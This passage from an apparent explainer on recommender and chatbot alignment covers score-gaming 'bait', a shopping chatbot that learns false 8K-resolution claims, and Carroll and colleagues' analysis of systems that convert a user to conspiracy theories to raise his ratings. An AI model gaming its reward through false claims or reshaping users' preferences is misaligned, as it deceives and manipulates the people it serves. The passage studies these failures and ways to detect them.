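| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.70 |

If training on reflective ratings raised the correlation from 0.5 to 0.7, Dana would gain more by using the new score to choose from 100 videos than by using the old score to choose from 1,000.

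In this table, choosing from more videos always helps Dana, even though the results fall further short of the scores. But in *RLHS*, more training on immediate ratings made customers worse off. That happens when the system or the people supplying it find new ways to raise the score.

To see how, split the score, before scaling, into Dana's true value $v$ and everything else that raises it, which we can call bait, $b$:

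$$\text{score} = v + b.$$

If $v$ and $b$ are independent, with variances of 1 and 3, the score has a standard deviation of 2 and correlates with $v$ at 0.5. A video two standard deviations above average then scores 4, of which we expect 1 to be value and 3 to be bait. Now suppose video makers discover that shouting adds 4 to a video's bait and subtracts 1 from its value. Shouting then raises the video's score by 3 while making the video worse. A model trained on older videos can't detect this problem if none of them had shouting.

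The shopping chatbot's bait was false claims about 8K resolution. A chatbot writes its own answers, so it can learn to produce bait during training without anyone supplying it.

A model that predicts reflective ratings would also score some superficial features too highly, such as an earnest title or a pleasant final screen. These are probably less harmful than false claims, but strong optimisation would still favour them. Switching to reflective ratings improves the target, but developers would still need to check how the system reaches it.

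A team can limit the damage by regularly collecting reflective ratings of whatever the system has started to recommend, since old ratings don't cover new kinds of bait. But if useful ratings take a week to arrive, a system that updates every hour can go wrong for a week before anyone notices.

It also helps to keep one measure out of training and use it only for checking. The live test of EASQ, Kuaishou's survey-trained recommender, partly relied on the same survey question that the system had been trained to predict. Dana's app could train on whether she says a video was worth her time, then check whether she still says so three months later. But if the team members try 50 versions of the recommender and keep whichever does best on the check, they are optimising for the check too.

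### When the system changes the rater

So far, Dana's preferences have stayed the same while the system learned to predict them. A recommender can also raise its ratings by changing what she likes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one +100. If showing him nothing scores zero, then the total after $H$ rounds is

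$$-100 + 100(H-1).$$

Over three or more rounds, the total is positive, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings will convert him. He sincerely approves afterwards, although he would have been appalled beforehand, and we can't tell from the ratings which judgement is right.

This is a serious problem for learning from later judgements. A system that maximises only the last rating has an even stronger incentive to convert Bob, because his initial objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard training on human comparisons of chatbot answers is similar, since people judge each answer after it may already have persuaded them.

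Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help. A system that plans only one step ahead won't try to convert Bob, because the first rating is bad, but it will serve clickbait, which gets clicks now and makes people trust the feed less later. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, but it can also learn to convert Bob.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead, and find a weakness in each.

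| What the system maximises | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's ratings at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| The person's final judgement of everything | It pays to shape whoever makes that judgement |
| What the person wanted at the start | People can't change their minds, and may end up unhappy |
| What they would have wanted over time without the system | The system can't help them develop better preferences, and may still influence them |
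| Ratings at each moment, with preferences kept on the course they would have taken anyway | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
| Only the next rating | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
| One set of preferences that someone judges to be correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person |
| Benefits that every version of the person would accept | Often, only doing nothing qualifies |

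A system that keeps to what people wanted at the start can hold them to a goal they come to regret, even though this approach sounds safest. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates it once he becomes a poet. Regularly retraining the system on his current wishes would help him, but the same approach wouldn't help Bob, who would ask for more conspiracy theories.

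The last objective in the table is their own proposal. Write $V_\theta(\pi)$ for the total value of a way of recommending, $\pi$, as judged by a version $\theta$ of the person. The system may use $\pi$ only if

$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\text{doing nothing}) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Among the options that pass, the rule picks one for which no alternative would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Suppose Dana would now rather see nothing than quarrels, but after watching them every night for a year she would want more. Both versions of her would be glad of the tap video. The app can then recommend the tap video but not the quarrels. This resembles the economists' rule of ranking one option above another only when all acceptable ways of ranking them agree. It has the same drawback, because the more versions of Dana the rule includes, the less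 the app can recommend.

The rule would also prohibit some changes that most people welcome. A good teacher, for example, may leave a student caring about things the student used to find pointless. Carroll and colleagues accept that beneficial influence may be the whole purpose of a teaching or therapy chatbot, and that someone must then judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. They point out that people help one another tolerably well without a complete theory of acceptable influence.

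The examples are deliberately simple. They show that an objective can reward harmful influence, but not that real systems learn to exert it, and a recommender may have much less power over someone's tastes than the system in the example has over Bob. The real problem is also harder because designers don't know exactly how each version of a person would rate everything, as the examples assume they do.

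A platform could measure its influence by giving a random group of new users a feed that isn't personalised, while other new users get the usual personalised one. After six months, both groups would take the same reflective review of the same 20 videos. If the users with personalised feeds rated videos of quarrels a point higher, personalisation would have changed what they endorse. The team could then show some of these users the ratings they gave when they joined and ask whether they are glad of the change. The feed would already have influenced these users, so the team should also ask new users, before the feed has had much effect, which changes in their tastes they would welcome.
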